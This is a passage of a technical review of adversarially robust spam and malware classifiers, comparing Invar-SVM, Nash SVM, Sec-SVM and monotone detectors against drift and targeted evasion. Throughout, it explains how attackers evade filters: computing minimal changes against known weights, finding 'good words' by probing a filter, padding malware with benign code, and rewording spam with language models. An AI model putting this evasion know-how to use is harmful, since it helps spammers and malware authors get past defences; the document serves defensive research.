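The new opponent may have contributed. Brückner and colleagues fixed K at 25 for all four collections, and the opponent deleted nearly that many words from each spam email, between 23.9 and 24.8 on average. It did not alter legitimate mail. A filter trained this way has to recognise spam with its 25 most telling words missing, so it may learn to flag emails on weak evidence. That would cause false alarms if real spammers changed their messages less than the opponent did. In the ECML test, where deletion training worked well, the opponent altered both classes. This was probably a better match for that task, because legitimate mail also changes from one inbox to another.

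In the Nash models, the sender could also add words. On the provider's mail, the sender in Nash logistic regression added 22.5 words to the average spam email and deleted 31.2. The Invar-SVM's opponent only deletes words, which may be one reason why both Nash models beat it so clearly.

Choosing how strong an opponent to assume was hard for every method. Brückner and colleagues trained on the 2,000 oldest emails and tried to tune the parameters on the next 2,000, hoping that these would already show some of the coming change. For Nash logistic regression, the setting that controls how much the sender may alter barely affected results on the tuning emails, although it did affect them on the test emails. They concluded that this setting is difficult to estimate without labelled future emails or other knowledge of the sender. They selected K = 25 by the same procedure, so it may not have suited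 the later emails either.

The chronological tests suggest that worst-case training can help a filter trained on a few hundred emails handle later mail, but that it does not reliably beat a well-tuned SVM. The stronger ECML result concerns a different kind of change.

### Why drift is not an attack

The spammers who wrote the messages in these collections were trying to get past filters, and some of their tricks probably appear in the test mail. But they wrote the messages before the researchers trained the classifiers, so they couldn't look for weaknesses in the weights being tested. Words appeared and disappeared for many reasons, including new products, new senders and other companies' filters. An attacker who knows the weights can consistently target a classifier's most important words, which these changes affect only some of the time.

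A filter's average catch rate also depends on which messages spammers send. Suppose a filter catches 95% of next year's spam. If one spammer then finds a template that gets through and sends a million copies of it, the filter catches none of that campaign, even though its weights have not changed. The 95% figure was correct for the mixture of messages it was measured on, but it did not cover a sender who keeps looking until something works.

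Brückner and colleagues illustrated the difference by simulating a sender. On unaltered mail from the email provider, the plain SVM had an F-measure of 0.955 and the Nash SVM had 0.939. After the sender changed its messages in the way the Nash model predicts, the plain SVM fell to 0.928 and the Nash SVM stayed at 0.939. The plain SVM's F-measure fell by between 0.019 and 0.029 on each of the four collections, although the sender had not chosen its changes to exploit that filter. The simulation did not include the Invar-SVM, which had scored lower than the plain SVM on unaltered mail, but that result does not show how the two would compare under attack.

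## How does it hold up when an attacker targets the classifier?

An attacker who knows a classifier's weights can calculate the smallest change to a malicious input that will get it classified as benign. This calculation is simple for linear classifiers, so researchers can measure exactly how much tampering each one withstands.

### The best attack on a linear classifier

Suppose the attacker can change an input in any direction, up to a total Euclidean distance of d. A change δ adds y w·δ to the margin. A scalar product can't fall below minus the product of the two lengths, so the margin drops by at most d‖w‖. The attacker gets the full drop by moving straight against the weight vector:

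x\* = x − y d w/‖w‖

The input reaches the boundary when d equals its margin divided by ‖w‖. The toy spam email has a margin of 3.5 and the toy filter's weight vector has a length of 1.76, so the attacker has to move the email a distance of 1.98.

An attacker who can only add words has fewer options, because only words that count towards legitimate mail help. The length of the part of the weight vector for those words then replaces ‖w‖. In the toy filter, those words are "meeting" and "regards" and the length is 0.67, so the distance rises to 5.22.

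| Word | Weight | Original count | Count at the boundary, any change | Count at the boundary, additions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| viagra | 1.5 | 2 | 0.31 | 2 |
| free | 0.5 | 2 | 1.44 | 2 |
| click | 0.4 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| meeting | −0.6 | 1 | 1.68 | 5.67 |
| regards | −0.3 | 1 | 1.34 | 3.33 |

A real spammer has to use whole words, so they need a slightly larger change. Pixel values are also limited, so an attacker altering an image can take small steps against the weights and stop changing each pixel once it reaches 0 or 1.

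An attacker can also evade a kernel SVM by changing the input in small steps, although the best direction changes along the way. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) proposes an attack of this kind for any classifier whose score has a gradient. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) reports that SVMs with linear and nonlinear kernels were both vulnerable to evasion on tasks that included handwritten digits and PDF malware, so a curved boundary does not by itself protect a classifier.

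With binary features, the usual budget is the number of features the attacker may switch. Removing a word helps the spammer if its weight points towards spam, and adding an absent word helps if its weight points towards legitimate mail. Either change lowers the margin by the absolute value of the weight. The best attack ranks the useful changes by that value and makes the largest ones first, until their sum exceeds the margin. (The formula that Rota Bulò and colleagues print for this attack leaves the chosen features as they were, but their text describes switching them.)

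If the toy filter recorded only whether each word was present, the email would score 1.5. Deleting "viagra" would bring the score to zero, and deleting "free" as well would get the email through. FDROP's modelled opponent ranks its changes in the same way but can only delete.

Switching one binary feature lowers the margin by at most the largest weight, so the attacker needs at least as many switches as the margin divided by that weight. Even weights help because they keep the largest weight small. In the earlier three-word example, the spammer needed one deletion against the uneven filter and three against the even one. The gap is smaller when measured by distance, 1 against 1.73, because switching k binary features moves an input by √k.

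### Attacks on digits, spam and PDF files

Rota Bulò and colleagues ran attacks like these on four linear classifiers: an ordinary SVM, the Invar-SVM, the Nash SVM and their own randomised version of the Nash SVM. In the randomised version, the designer chooses a probability distribution over weights and the attacker chooses one over altered examples. Each tries to minimise their own expected loss.

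Rota Bulò and colleagues tested whether the defences would still work against an attacker whose strategy none of the robust classifiers was designed for, since real attackers have no reason to behave as a designer assumes. Their attacker knew the exact weights of each classifier and made the most damaging changes the budget allowed.

They plotted the detection rate against the amount of manipulation in security evaluation curves, averaged over five repetitions. The detection rate is the share of malicious examples a classifier detects when it wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. Without a fixed false alarm rate, a classifier that flagged everything would look perfectly robust.

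| Task | Features | Allowed changes | Detection without attack | Detection under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 and 3 | 784 pixels | Any, within the pixel range | Almost 100% for all four | Nash SVM and randomised version similar, Nash SVM better than SVM |
| Digits, 6 and 7 | 784 pixels | Any, within the pixel range | Almost 100% for all four | Invar-SVM and randomised version similar, both better than Nash SVM, which beat SVM |
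| Spam | 1,000 words, present or absent | Adding or removing words | Very high and similar for all four | Only Invar-SVM and randomised version better than SVM |
| PDF malware | 114 keywords | Additions only | Slightly lower for Invar-SVM and randomised version | Invar-SVM and randomised version significantly better than the other two |

For the digits, Rota Bulò and colleagues used 1,000 training images per pair. They published examples of altered digits at a distance of 2.5 for the first pair and 5 for the second. A distance of 2.5 equals changing every pixel by about 9% of its range, or switching about six pixels from black to white. Against the robust classifiers, the altered digits looked more like the other digit in the pair, because making a digit look merely unusual was not enough to fool them.

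The Invar-SVM outperformed the Nash SVM on 6 and 7. This surprised the researchers because the test measured manipulation by distance, which is how the Nash SVM models its opponent, while the Invar-SVM limits the number of manipulated features. The researchers report no such lead on 1 and 3.

The spam came from TREC 2007. They drew the training and validation sets, of 1,000 emails each, from the first 5,000 messages in the collection, and about 2,000 test emails from the next 5,000. The test mail was only slightly newer than the training mail, so drift probably had little effect. They attribute the result to the Invar-SVM and the randomised classifier spreading their weight more evenly, which forced the attacker to change more words to lower the score by the same amount. They do not report how even the weights were, but their explanation agrees with Biggio and colleagues' earlier comparison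 of filters trained on the same mail.

The PDF test used 5,993 malicious files and 5,951 legitimate ones. The attacker could only add keywords, as in the PDF experiment described earlier. The reason the Invar-SVM should help here is less obvious. Rota Bulò and colleagues set only a limit K on the number of features its modelled opponent could change, which suggests that they used FDROP, whose opponent deletes features.

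A likely reason is that FDROP also deletes features from legitimate training examples. The most damaging of these deletions remove the keywords that best identify a file as legitimate, so training spreads the negative weights over more keywords. An attacker exploits those weights by adding innocent content. If this is the reason, the benefit depends on altering training examples from both classes. The version that Brückner and colleagues tested on later mail altered only spam, so it would not have had this effect.

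The small loss of detection on untouched PDF files fits a more general explanation from Rota Bulò and colleagues. Training against an attacker moves the boundary closer to the legitimate examples, so malicious inputs have to resemble them more closely to get through, but the classifier also flags more legitimate inputs. If the false alarm rate is held fixed, it misses more malware instead. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* makes a similar argument for a tight boundary, adding that a file that must still contain a working exploit may be unable to resemble legitimate files closely.

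The paper gives the detection rates under attack only as plotted curves, so the order of the classifiers is clearer than the size of the differences. The spam results also depend on a small number of legitimate emails. If the test sets had the same mix as the whole collection, 1% of the legitimate mail was about seven messages, and a few unusual ones could have moved the threshold noticeably. The five repetitions drew on the same blocks of 5,000 emails, so they don't measure how the result would vary from one mail system to another.

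### How tuning affects the result

Rota Bulò and colleagues tuned every classifier, including the ordinary SVM, by simulating the attack on the validation set and keeping the settings with the largest area under the security evaluation curve. For the Invar-SVM they tried seven values of K between 8 and 63 and five values of C. For the ordinary SVM they tried only the five values of C.

When the budget is a number of changes, this area equals the average number of changes needed to evade the filter. Suppose four spam emails get through after 1, 3, 3 and 9 changes. The filter detects 100% of them with no changes, 75% with one or two, 25% with three to eight, and none with nine. Adding up the detection rates for each budget gives 4, which is also the average of the four numbers of changes. Zhang and colleagues call such a measure the hardness of evasion. Tuning for the largest area therefore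 makes evasion harder on average, but the average can be misleading. In this example, three of the four emails get through within three changes.

Brückner and colleagues tuned for a different goal, choosing K on newer emails that nobody had altered to attack their filters. They also tested on unaltered mail, where the Invar-SVM performed worse than both the plain SVM and the Nash SVM. Under Rota Bulò's attack on spam, however, it was more robust than either.

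The two studies are compatible because they measured different things and tuned for them. A setting that loses a little accuracy to withstand 20 targeted changes will look poor on mail without such changes. Tuning on clean data carries the opposite risk of choosing too small a K.

A designer who knows the classifier's weights can compute the best attack on it, and so can tune on attacked data despite usually having no examples of future attacks. This makes attacks easier to prepare for than drift, which a designer can't calculate in advance. The designer still has to guess which changes the attacker can make and how many. Rota Bulò and colleagues used the same kind of attack for tuning and testing, so their results show how the Invar-SVM performs when that guess is right.

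The lowest value of K tested was 8, so tuning could not select an ordinary SVM. With only 114 keywords, allowing for even 8 changes may be a strong assumption, which could have contributed to the lower detection rate on untouched PDF files.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A defence can look strong only because the attack was designed against a different classifier. Suppose a spammer gets past the ordinary filter by misspelling "viagra". A filter trained with FDROP relies less on that word and may still catch the email, but the spammer could look for the words the new filter relies on and change those instead. A fair test therefore recalculates the attack for each classifier, as Rota Bulò and colleagues did.

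Keeping the weights secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can train a substitute filter and use it to work out what changes to make, as in the feature selection experiments described earlier.

In *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2012) tested their own robust SVM with attacks that did not match the assumptions used to train it. They moved each malicious example part of the way towards a randomly chosen legitimate one, sometimes much further than the classifier had been prepared for. The direction of these attacks did not depend on the classifier's weights, so a more capable attacker could do more damage with the same amount of change. Their comparison included an ordinary SVM and a one-class SVM, but no Invar-SVM.

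A test should also allow more than K deletions. If a training email has no loss under FDROP, its margin is still at least 1 after the worst K deletions, so an attacker limited to deletion needs more than K of them to get it misclassified. How many more depends on the email. Suppose K = 1 and an email has two spam words contributing 1.1 each and an innocent word contributing −0.1. Its margin is 2.1, which falls to 1 after one deletion and to −0.1 after two, so the classifier fails at K + 1 deletions. With K = 5, an email with ten words contributing 0.2 each also has a margin of exactly 1 after K deletions, but the attacker has to delete all ten words, or 2K, to bring its margin to zero.

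The same problem affects newer detectors trained on simulated attacks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) developed an attack that looks for the smallest set of changes to binary features. Two Android malware detectors trained on simulated attacks resisted it better when the attacker could make only a few changes. With no limit on changes, the attack succeeded 99.45% of the time against one and 96.62% against the other.

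A success rate near 100% is weaker evidence against a classifier than it sounds, because an attacker with no limit on changes can eventually turn almost any malicious list of features into a legitimate one. For a linear classifier, the formulas above give how much change this takes. It is more useful to know how many changes the attacker needs and whether the malware would still work after them, so the whole curve is more informative than its last point.

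Attacks on lists of features can also differ from attacks on real programs. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) describes retraining an SVM for Android malware on simulated changes to its features, then testing it with modified apps. The retrained SVM withstood 80% or 69% of one set of real attacks and 53% or 55% of another, depending on the simulated attack used for retraining. Against a third set, one retrained version did slightly worse than the original SVM. A security evaluation curve based only on simulated feature changes can therefore make a classifier look more secure than it is.

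### Tests since 2016

No later study appears to have repeated a targeted attack on the Invar-SVM, perhaps because few people use it. *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks* lists complexity, theoretical requirements and the time and memory needed for training among the reasons earlier secure learning methods had not been widely used in practice.

The closest recent evidence concerns Sec-SVM, a linear SVM that caps the size of every weight to keep the weights even, without simulating an attacker during training. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) tested Sec-SVM and a plain SVM, both using 10,000 binary features, on 224,965 Android apps from Google Play. They trained the detectors on apps from 2021, updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and measured performance from July 2022 to December 2024.

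The attackers could add up to 100 fragments of code from harmless apps to each malicious app. A single fragment may bring in several features. The table gives the average share of detected malware that each attacker got through:

| How the attacker chose fragments | What the attacker knew | Plain SVM | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Verdicts only | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| At random, from those that add a feature the detector uses | Verdicts and features | 97.0% | 99.6% |
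| By a search guided by the detector's scores | Verdicts, features and scores | 78.4% | 72.9% |
| At random, keeping those that lowered the score | Verdicts, features and scores | 100% | 100% |
| By the greatest reduction in score | The whole model | 100% | 100% |

The random attacks are perhaps the most worrying, because an attacker who knew only whether an app had passed could get about two thirds of the detected malware through by adding harmless code at random. A linear score is a sum, so enough benign features can outweigh any number of malicious ones, even if each benign feature has little weight. For example, Herzog and colleagues kept Sec-SVM's weights between -0.5 and 0.5. An app with a margin of 3 then needs at least seven added features to get through, but 100 code fragments may supply far more than that.

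The Invar-SVM did better against additions to PDF files, possibly because the PDF classifiers had only 114 keywords and the attacker soon ran out of useful ones to add. With 10,000 features, the attacker has many more innocent ones to choose from, and because the weight is spread over them, can keep lowering the score by small amounts.

However, Herzog and colleagues did not test Sec-SVM under the conditions most favourable to it. They checked its settings against performance on six months of unattacked apps. With a tighter cap, it might have withstood more additions but been less accurate on ordinary apps. They also report results only for the full budget of 100 fragments, which they describe as a stress test. Sec-SVM may have needed more fragments than the plain SVM before it failed, but the published success rates would not show this.

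Without an attack, the F-measure was 0.269 for Sec-SVM and 0.305 for the plain SVM, so the cap lowered the F-measure and gave no protection at this budget. Retraining on the altered apps helped a little. The attacker who knew the whole model still evaded the plain SVM every time, but evaded Sec-SVM 86% to 90% of the time, depending on how far the attacker pushed each app past the boundary. Even so, Sec-SVM's F-measure fell to 0.055 or lower. Only detectors whose score can never fall when an app gains features were immune to all five attackers. One of these, a linear SVM with no negative weights, had an F-measure of 0.236.

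Language models have made it easy to reword emails. *Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era* (2025) reports that rewording by a language model lowered the accuracy of an SVM by 9.0 percentage points, of logistic regression by 8.25 and of naive Bayes by 6.5. Changes aimed at a particular filter could lower its accuracy further, because a language model may replace many words that hardly affect the score and leave some important ones in place.

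Language models undermine the assumption that a spammer will change only a few words. Teo and colleagues allowed their modelled spammer to change 10 or 14 words per email, but a language model can replace most of the words in a message and keep its meaning. A spammer who can also see the filter's decisions can generate many versions and send the ones that pass. A filter trained to withstand a small number of word changes has no guarantee against this, even if it handles ten carefully chosen changes well.

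## Which manipulations fall outside what it was trained on?

Training an Invar-SVM limits how many training examples an opponent could get misclassified by making the allowed changes, since each misclassified example adds at least 1 to the total worst-case loss. If the average worst-case loss over 4,000 training emails is 0.1, the opponent can get at most 400 of them misclassified. This bound holds only for those 4,000 emails and the chosen K, l and u, so it doesn't cover emails that arrive later.

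### Certificates for individual emails

For a linear classifier, the designer can compute a separate guarantee, or certificate, for each new email, using the same routine that finds the worst rescaling in FSCALE training. The routine needs a label, and the filter's own decision can serve as one. If the filter classifies the email as spam, the designer sets y to +1, applies the K most damaging changes and checks the remaining score. If the score is still positive, no rescaling of up to K words by factors between l and u can get this email classified as legitimate. Because the routine finds the exact worst case, a negative score means that the changes it returns would get the email classified as legitimate.

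The toy spam email, which scores 3.5, gives these results:

| Allowed changes | Worst score | Decision guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one word | 0.5 | Yes |
| Delete two words | −0.5 | No |
| Multiply any number of counts by 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Multiply one count by 0.5 to 8 | −0.7 | No |

A certificate does not mean the decision is correct, because a spam email that the filter misses can have one too. The certificate also covers only further changes to the email as it arrived. If a spammer has already deleted "viagra", the routine cannot restore it. Certificates are therefore more useful for testing a filter on unaltered mail than for judging mail that a spammer may already have edited.

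The designer can estimate how the filter will do on future mail by computing certificates for a held-out sample and counting the emails that the filter misclassifies or fails to certify. *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features Corrupted* (Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues, 2019) uses a standard statistical bound for a similar purpose. With m held-out examples, the chance that the true failure rate exceeds the measured one by more than ε is at most exp(−2mε²). For 1,000 emails and a gap of five percentage points, that is less than 1%. The bound assumes that future emails, before any tampering, come from the same source as the sample. The ECML test emails came from other people's inboxes, so a bound computed on the original inbox would not have applied.

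Mesterharm and colleagues also consider a stronger opponent, who can set a limited number of features to any value. No linear classifier can withstand this, because a single feature with a nonzero weight can outweigh all the others if its value is large enough. FSCALE avoids the problem by assuming that no factor exceeds u. Mesterharm and colleagues instead divide the features among several classifiers and take a majority vote. If 900 features are split into nine groups of 100, each altered feature can change only one vote, however extreme its value. In a test with 25 classifiers that recognised italic letters, the error was about 6% on unaltered data, and they calculated that it could not exceed about 10% on the test data if an opponent altered five features.

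### Words that were not in the email

FSCALE's opponent can multiply word counts but cannot insert a word that the email doesn't contain. Suppose the toy filter also has a weight of −0.8 for "invoice", which does not occur in the spam email. If the spammer inserts it five times, the score falls from 3.5 to −0.5 and the email gets through. No value of u covers this case, because multiplying a count of zero by any factor still gives zero.

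Descriptions of the method can make FSCALE's coverage sound broader than it is. Teo and colleagues introduce FSCALE by describing spammers who insert common words. They equate this with raising word counts, but their formula multiplies the counts instead. Rota Bulò and colleagues write that the Invar-SVM deals with "feature addition, deletion, and rescaling". This is true of the general method, which accepts any set of transformations, but FSCALE covers additions only of words already in the message. The chapter in *Dataset Shift*, edited by Quiñonero Candela and colleagues, is more careful, acknowledging that spammers may add good words or change spellings but limiting its own model to deletion.

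Altering legitimate training emails can still give some indirect protection by discouraging large negative weights, as it may have done in the PDF test, but it puts no limit on the damage from added words. FSCALE raises the count of an innocent word in spam too, but only if some training spam contains it. It does not correct for a word that appears often in legitimate mail and never in spam, which is the kind of word a spammer would most like to add.

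Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many such words a spammer needs. They trained two linear filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and tested them on 10,000 messages from the first week of May 2004. One filter was naive Bayes and the other was a maximum entropy model, which is another name for logistic regression. Both wrongly flagged 10% of legitimate mail. The table gives the number of added words that would get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages the spammer must first send in brackets:

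| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Makes detection more likely | Makes detection more likely |
| Common English words | 898 (0) | 845 (0) |
| Words much commoner in ordinary English than in spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| The first good words found by testing the filter | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| The best good words found by testing the filter | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

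The table shows the collection of English text that worked best against each filter where Lowd and Meek tried several. Random words backfired because spammers already used them and the filters had learned to associate many of them with spam.

The spammer starts with a legitimate message and turns it into a spam message one word at a time, stopping as soon as the filter labels it spam. The spammer then adds each candidate word in turn to this barely spam message, and any word that gets it through is a good word. To find the best good words, the spammer adds a word typical of spam to the message and checks which good words still get it through.

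The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on untouched mail, but it was easier to defeat by sending test messages. Its most negative word weight was 63% of what was needed to get the median blocked spam through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek trained it with a stronger penalty on large weights, the spammer needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes. They note that SVMs, like maximum entropy models, are trained to separate the classes, so an ordinary SVM may well have the same weakness.

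Teo and colleagues let their modelled spammer change up to 10 or 14 words. An Invar-SVM trained with those settings would still have no guarantee against a spammer who adds nine good words, because the guarantee doesn't cover words that are new to the email.

Frequent retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. Before retraining, their attacks cut the amount of blocked spam by 63% to almost 100%. After they retrained the filters on attacked messages, the filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. Retraining worked well against word lists the filters had already encountered, but a spammer could search for new good words after each update. Li and Vorobeychik call retraining a weak solution for this reason. They add that it requires people to label many messages, and that attackers can corrupt labels supplied by the public.

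A designer could instead add insertions to the transformation set. If the opponent may insert m words into each spam email, they do the most damage to a linear filter that counts words by inserting m copies of the word with the most negative weight in the vocabulary. This worst case is easy to find, so the general training method can use it, and it also provides a certificate. If "invoice" has the most negative weight in the toy filter, no choice of four inserted words can get the spam email through, because the score would still be at least 0.3.

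### Replacing a word with an equivalent

Spammers can also swap a word for a synonym or another spelling. If the new word is not in the filter's vocabulary, as with "v1agra", the swap has the same effect as a deletion, which FDROP covers. If it is in the vocabulary, the swap combines a deletion with an insertion. Suppose the spammer replaces both uses of "free" in the toy email with "complimentary". Deleting "free" lowers the score from 3.5 to 2.5. If "complimentary" has a weight of 0.2, the score ends at 2.9, so preparing for the deletion was enough. If it has a weight of −0.2, the score falls to 2.1, lower than deletion alone could have made it.

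The number of swaps is a bigger problem. A spammer can replace 20 words with synonyms and keep the message's meaning, whereas deleting 20 words may ruin it. A value of K chosen for word deletion can therefore be much too small for word replacement.

Li and Vorobeychik built this difference into the attacker's costs. Their attacker looks for the lowest-cost way to change its ideal email so that it evades the filter, and sends the original if that cost exceeds a budget. Earlier models measured cost by distance, so if every feature is binary and equally important, replacing "money" with "cash" costs 2, because one feature disappears and another appears. Li and Vorobeychik put such words in an equivalence class and assign zero cost to swaps within it. With a budget of 5, the attacker can make two such replacements under the distance measure and any number under the new one.

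The experiments tested attacks on three data sets. The Enron email data had 3,172 training and 2,000 test emails in each of five rounds. Ling-Spam had 1,158 training and 289 test emails, and a collection of internet advertisements had 476 training and 119 test examples. In one setting the attacker had a cost budget of 5 and could test five versions, and in another the attacker had a budget of 20 and could test ten. Lowd and Meek's spammer used thousands of tests, so these results may understate what a patient attacker could do.

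How well one of their two remedies, merging equivalent words into a single feature, worked depended heavily on the data. On Enron it often did significantly better than the Stackelberg models of Brückner and Scheffer. On Ling-Spam it did relatively poorly, although even the ordinary SVM had a fairly low error there.

Their other remedy is a bilevel program, which nests one optimisation problem inside another. The outer problem chooses the filter's weights to minimise the loss on legitimate mail and attacked spam. The inner problem finds the successful evasion that takes the least effort for each spam email, given those weights. The complete program was too large to solve, so Li and Vorobeychik grouped the spam into 100 clusters and used the average of each cluster to represent one attacker. They started with a few random attacks, solved for the weights, added the attackers' best responses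 to those weights and repeated until no new attacks appeared. Teo and colleagues' procedure also adds worst cases as training finds them, but their opponent maximises the filter's loss, while Li and Vorobeychik's looks for the email that gets through with the least effort.

The bilevel program had lower error under attack than ordinary classifiers and the Stackelberg models on all three data sets. It penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights to zero, but it used more features when the attacker was more persistent.

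*Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) reports that the program can handle only dozens of features, so it introduces a simpler method that trains any classifier, attacks it, adds the successful attacks to the training data and trains again. This method handled thousands of features and usually stopped after 5 to 20 rounds. If it stops because no new attacks appear, the training loss is an upper bound on the loss under the modelled attack. As with the Invar-SVM, the bound covers only that attack on the training examples. In the same study, attacks did more harm as the equivalence classes grew from words differing by up to two letters to words differing by up to four.

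They also criticise the opponent in Teo and colleagues' model as overly conservative. A spammer gains nothing more by pushing an email far past the decision boundary, but the hinge loss keeps rising with distance, so an Invar-SVM may sacrifice accuracy to reduce losses that no real spammer would try to cause. This objection does not affect the certificates, which depend only on whether the decision changes.

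### Changes to real files and emails

So far, the opponent has edited a list of features, but a real attacker edits an email or a program, from which the classifier extracts the features. Malware researchers call the set of possible feature lists the feature space and the set of possible files the problem space. Turning a list back into a file can be difficult. *REPLICANT* (2026) calls this the inverse mapping problem and explains that feature extraction usually loses information and cannot be reversed. *Tarallo* (2025), a study of attacks on detectors that monitor a program's behaviour, adds that some feature lists may correspond to no working program. For example, an app may need to request permission to send text messages. FDROP's opponent can delete the permission from the list and keep the feature that records that the app sends messages, but an attacker who removed the permission from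 the real app would break it.

Impossible feature lists in the transformation set make an Invar-SVM more conservative than necessary, but they do not invalidate its certificates. If no list in the set changes the decision, no real file with one of those lists can change it. Real edits can also produce feature lists outside the set, which is more dangerous. Herzog and colleagues describe feature-space attacks as a theoretical upper bound on what an attacker can do, but for an Invar-SVM this is true only if the set includes the effect of every edit the attacker can make.

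A single edit often changes many features. Suppose a detector uses the proportion of a file taken up by each of the 256 possible byte values. An attacker can double the file's length by padding it with copies of one value, and the program will still run. The padding halves the proportions of the other 255 values. Each of these changes is within FSCALE's limits when l is 0.5, but there are far more of them than a K of 10 allows.

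Features that record short sequences of bytes have a similar problem. *Hamm-Grams* (2026) gives the example of replacing a machine instruction that sets a value to zero with a different instruction that does the same. If the features are five-byte sequences, changing two neighbouring bytes can alter up to six overlapping sequences. The paper proposes sequences with wildcards, which match both versions, much as a merged feature can match both "viagra" and "v1agra".

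Inserting words into an email is also less precise in practice than in the model. Lowd and Meek point out that a filter might detect a bare list of good words, so a spammer could look online for ordinary paragraphs that contain many of them. But those paragraphs would also contain other words. If a spammer pastes a sentence containing "invoice", "meeting" and "click" into the toy email, the first two lower the score by 1.4, but "click" raises it by 0.4. Copying code from a harmless app into a malicious one also adds unwanted features. Herzog and colleagues call these side effects and include them in their simulated attacks.

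Some recent attacks avoid the inverse mapping problem by editing the file directly. According to *PhantomCall* (2026), these attacks keep every altered Windows program runnable, whereas changing a program's feature list may not yield a valid program. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) similarly restricts the attacker to a fixed set of actions that preserve what the program does.

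In principle, an Invar-SVM could train on such actions. The routine would apply the allowed edits to the real file, extract the features again and return the version with the greatest loss. Training would still be a convex problem, but the search would be difficult. With 20 possible edits, there are 3.2 million ordered sequences of five, and the routine would have to examine them all for every training file each time the weights changed. A faster search that missed the worst sequence would give no guarantee.

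### Features that an attacker can only increase

Another approach is to choose features that an attacker cannot change in a useful direction. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, argue that limits on the amount of change make little sense for malware. A spam image has to look right to the recipient, but nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious program, so the attacker can add as much useless material as they like. They also reject relying on features that an attacker cannot change at all, since added material can alter almost any feature of a file. They instead use features that the attacker can only increase, together with a monotone classifier, whose malware score never falls when a feature increases. The attacker therefore cannot lower the score, however many changes they make.

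They selected 40 such features for Windows programs, including the number of sections in the file and the number of functions it imports. Standard feature sets have thousands. Byte proportions do not qualify, because padding can reduce them. The guarantee assumes that the attacker lacks the program's source code, because an attacker who had it could remove imported functions.

They also prove that any robust detector is equivalent to some transformation of the features followed by a monotone classifier. Their system ERDALT tries to learn that transformation from examples of attacks. For example, if an attacker replaces a call to the Windows function CreateFile with a call to CreateFileEx, one count falls by 1 and the other rises by 1. Their sum stays the same, so ERDALT can learn to use the sum. This resembles Li and Vorobeychik's merged features, except that the designer does not have to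 list the equivalents. ERDALT's guarantee holds only if training includes every kind of change the attacker can make and each kind always changes the features by the same amounts. Padding a file violates the second condition, because its effect on the byte proportions depends on what the file already contains.

Monotone detectors tend to be less accurate because harmless features cannot count in a program's favour. Herzog and colleagues cite an earlier one whose detection rate fell by about 13%. Their own detector, MalSets, reduces this loss of accuracy. It converts each feature into a list of numbers and keeps only the largest value in each position, instead of adding the values up. If an app's features have values of 0.9 and 0.2 in one position and the attacker adds a feature with −0.5, the sum falls from 1.1 to 0.6, but the maximum stays at 0.9. MalSets was among the detectors that withstood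 all five attackers in the Android test, and it had the highest F-measure under attack of all the detectors.

MalSets also accepts features that were not in the training data. In Herzog and colleagues' Android data, 85% of the distinct features in the test period had never appeared in the training year. A detector with a fixed vocabulary ignores such features, so an attacker can hide a suspicious component by renaming it. But the guarantee for MalSets covers only added features. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can also use removal and disguise, but leave both out of their study.

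For spam, that is a serious limitation because spammers can easily delete or misspell words. A designer could combine the two kinds of protection by training FDROP with no negative weights allowed. This constraint is linear, so the training problem is still a convex quadratic program. Inserted words could then never lower the score, and a certificate for K deletions would also cover any number of insertions, provided preprocessing does not shrink the other features as the email gets longer. Like other monotone detectors, the filter would probably be less accurate on unaltered mail.

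## Can a classifier be made too invariant?

A transformation set can also be too broad, as when it lets a 6 rotate into a 9 or "Viagra" become "diagram". A classifier trained with such a set learns to label some 9s as 6s and mail about diagrams as spam. Researchers call an input an invariance-based adversarial example if its true class has changed but the classifier's prediction has not. An evasion attack does the reverse, changing the prediction but not the true class.

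### When the allowed versions of two classes overlap

Suppose 6s have the label +1 and 9s have the label −1, and an allowed rotation turns one of the training 6s into an exact copy of a training 9. If the classifier gives that image a score of s, the worst-case loss is at least 1 − s for the 6 and at least 1 + s for the 9. The two losses add up to at least 2, whatever the weights. Setting all the weights to zero also gives a total of 2 and avoids the weight penalty, so using any pixel cannot improve the training objective for these two images.

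If the training set contains no such 9, no example counteracts the mistake. Training then pushes the score of the rotated 6 towards 1 or more, and the classifier learns to classify it as a 6. The same happens with "diagram" if the word never occurs in the legitimate training mail.

A smaller penalty for errors on extreme transformations, which Teo and colleagues suggested but did not test, would help only a little here. If the penalty for the extreme rotation is 0.1, the two losses add up to at least 1.1, and to exactly 1.1 for every s between −1 and 0.1. Confidently classifying the image as a 6 no longer reduces the total loss, but a narrow 6 still gives the same total as a clear 9. Removing the rotation from the set solves the problem, because only the 9's own loss then affects s.

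### The cost of a large K

With feature deletion, K determines how much the classes overlap. Suppose a spam email contains "viagra", "free", "click", "meeting" and "regards" once each, and is the only training example, with C = 1 and no bias. FDROP treats the five words alike, so they all get the same weight:

| K | Weight of each word | Score, intact email | Score, worst deletion | Worst-case loss |
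|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
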